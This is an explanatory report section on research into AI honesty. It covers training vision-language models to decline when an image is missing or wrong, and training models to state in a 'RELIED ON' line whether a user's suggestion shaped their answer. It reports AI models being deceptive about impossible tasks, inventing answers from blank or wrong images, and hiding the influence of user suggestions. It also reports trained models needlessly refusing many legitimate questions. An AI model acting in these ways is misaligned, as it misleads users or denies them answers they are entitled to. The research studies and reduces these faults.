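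OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't do impossible tasks, such as those that depended on a missing chart. In tests of the same kinds, the model was then deceptive far less often than o3. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions from other researchers that includes many with no proper answer. Gpt-5-thinking declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. The tests are scored differently, but the results suggest that learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't fully carry over to admitting that a question has no answer.

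*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the October 2026 paper that traced mirages to training examples with no missing images, also tested a remedy. In the first stage, the part of the model that connects images to text learns to match a question with the right image. In the second stage, the model receives every training question four times. It should answer the one time it has the right image. It should decline the other three times, when the image is black, comes from a different field, or comes from the same field but isn't the one the question is about, such as another patient's X-ray.

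The researchers applied this to ten open models, most with 7 to 12 billion weights, and repeated the training for some. They also counted an answer as a "mirage" if it treated a wrong image as the right one. Across 15 training runs, the mirage rate on black and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The next table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs.

| | Before training | After training |
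|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages with an image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages with a wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Needless refusals with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model learned to detect empty images almost perfectly, but it still often accepted the wrong image from the right field. Accepting the wrong image is the more worrying mistake for a hospital, because someone else's chest X-ray looks like a normal upload.

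The drawback is needless refusals (last row), which ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, although only the random elements of training differed. Another model, InternVL3-8B, varied even more. One run left it with a mirage rate of 13.5% and needless refusals of 6.2%. The other reduced mirages to 2.9%, but the model then refused to answer for 44.3% of the right images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A user who sent that version the right photo would often be told that it didn't show what they had asked about.

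Developers can adjust the balance between needless refusals and mirages after training. The researchers reduced one version's needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% by making the first word of a refusal less probable, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. Instructing the original model to decline when appropriate reduced mirages to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of the right images.

Further experiments showed that Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed training on missing and wrong images, and that general practice at refusing was not enough. Training only on right images raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, which supports the paper's explanation of how mirages arise. When the training also included unanswerable questions about right images, with refusals as the correct reply, the rate was still 77.3%. Training on all four kinds of image brought it down to 6.1%.

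The training also made the model less sensitive to the format of the request. An instruction to answer directly raised the original model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but the trained version's only from 13.9% to 15.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty with charts when users demanded only a number. Similar training might help, though nobody has reported trying it on a leading commercial model.

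### Training models to state what they relied on

A model should decline when a source is missing, but when the sources are present, it has to report which one it used. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this by adding a suggested answer to a question and telling the model to end its reply with a line starting "RELIED ON". There, the model had to name the suggestion if its answer depended on it, and otherwise write "none".

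To find out whether the answer did depend on the suggestion, the researchers asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it but gave that answer at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model had given another answer anyway, or gave the suggested one at least three times without help. They left out the cases in between. The main score is

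Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model that always or never credits the user scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of these, but also 23% of suggestions that had made no difference, which gives ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of those that had made no difference, so users could learn almost nothing from whether it credited them.

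These omissions can make one person's guess look like two independent opinions. Suppose a user writes, "I think the bridge opened in 1964, but I'm not sure." If the model answers "1964" only because of that sentence and reports that it relied on nothing, the user may take the answer as confirmation.

The researchers then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on their own replies, changing only the last line of each reply to match the results of the runs without the added information. The table shows the errors on user suggestions before and after training.

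| Model | Influential suggestions not credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

A much simpler rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the model's answer matches it, does nearly as well on these questions. It would score between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But users can already see whether the answers match. When they do, it is harder to tell whether the model would have given that answer anyway. In those cases the simple rule scores 0.50, while the first three models in the table scored between 0.74 and 0.82 after training.

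Teaching a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not have the same effect. After this training, Qwen3-8B reached 0.74 in its reasoning, which users don't see, but stayed at 0.50 in the line they do see. This resembles the earlier finding that models can have information about a prefilled reply without mentioning it. Here, only training the final answer itself made the model report the suggestion.

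The skill carried over only partly to other sources. After training on suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and another AI's answers, the models also became better at crediting hints in a question's metadata, but they barely improved at crediting notes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. When Qwen3-8B was trained on user suggestions alone, it learned to credit either the user or nothing, and its score for reporting tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training a model to report one kind of influence could therefore make its reports about other sources less accurate.

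The trained models may partly infer a suggestion's influence from how hard the question is, rather than detect it directly, because a suggestion is more likely to change an answer that the model was unsure of. Zhou, Sang and colleagues found that their models did better than confidence alone would allow, but they do not claim that the models introspect. An accurate "RELIED ON" line is useful to a user however the model produces it. The researchers also warn that users might read "RELIED ON: none" as proof that the answer came from the model's own knowledge, even though the models still made mistakes in about one in six responses.

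"None" also doesn't show whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out. A more direct test would have a model label each claim in a reply as something it was told, perceived or computed, then score the labels against what happened. No such test seems to have appeared yet, though the "RELIED ON" experiment comes closest. Researchers could build one from existing methods by removing a document, editing a photo and checking a calculator's log in the same conversation. The test would need to allow more than one label per claim. If a user gives the price of a ticket and sends a photo of four children, the total cost depends on the price the model was told, the number of children it saw and the multiplication it did.
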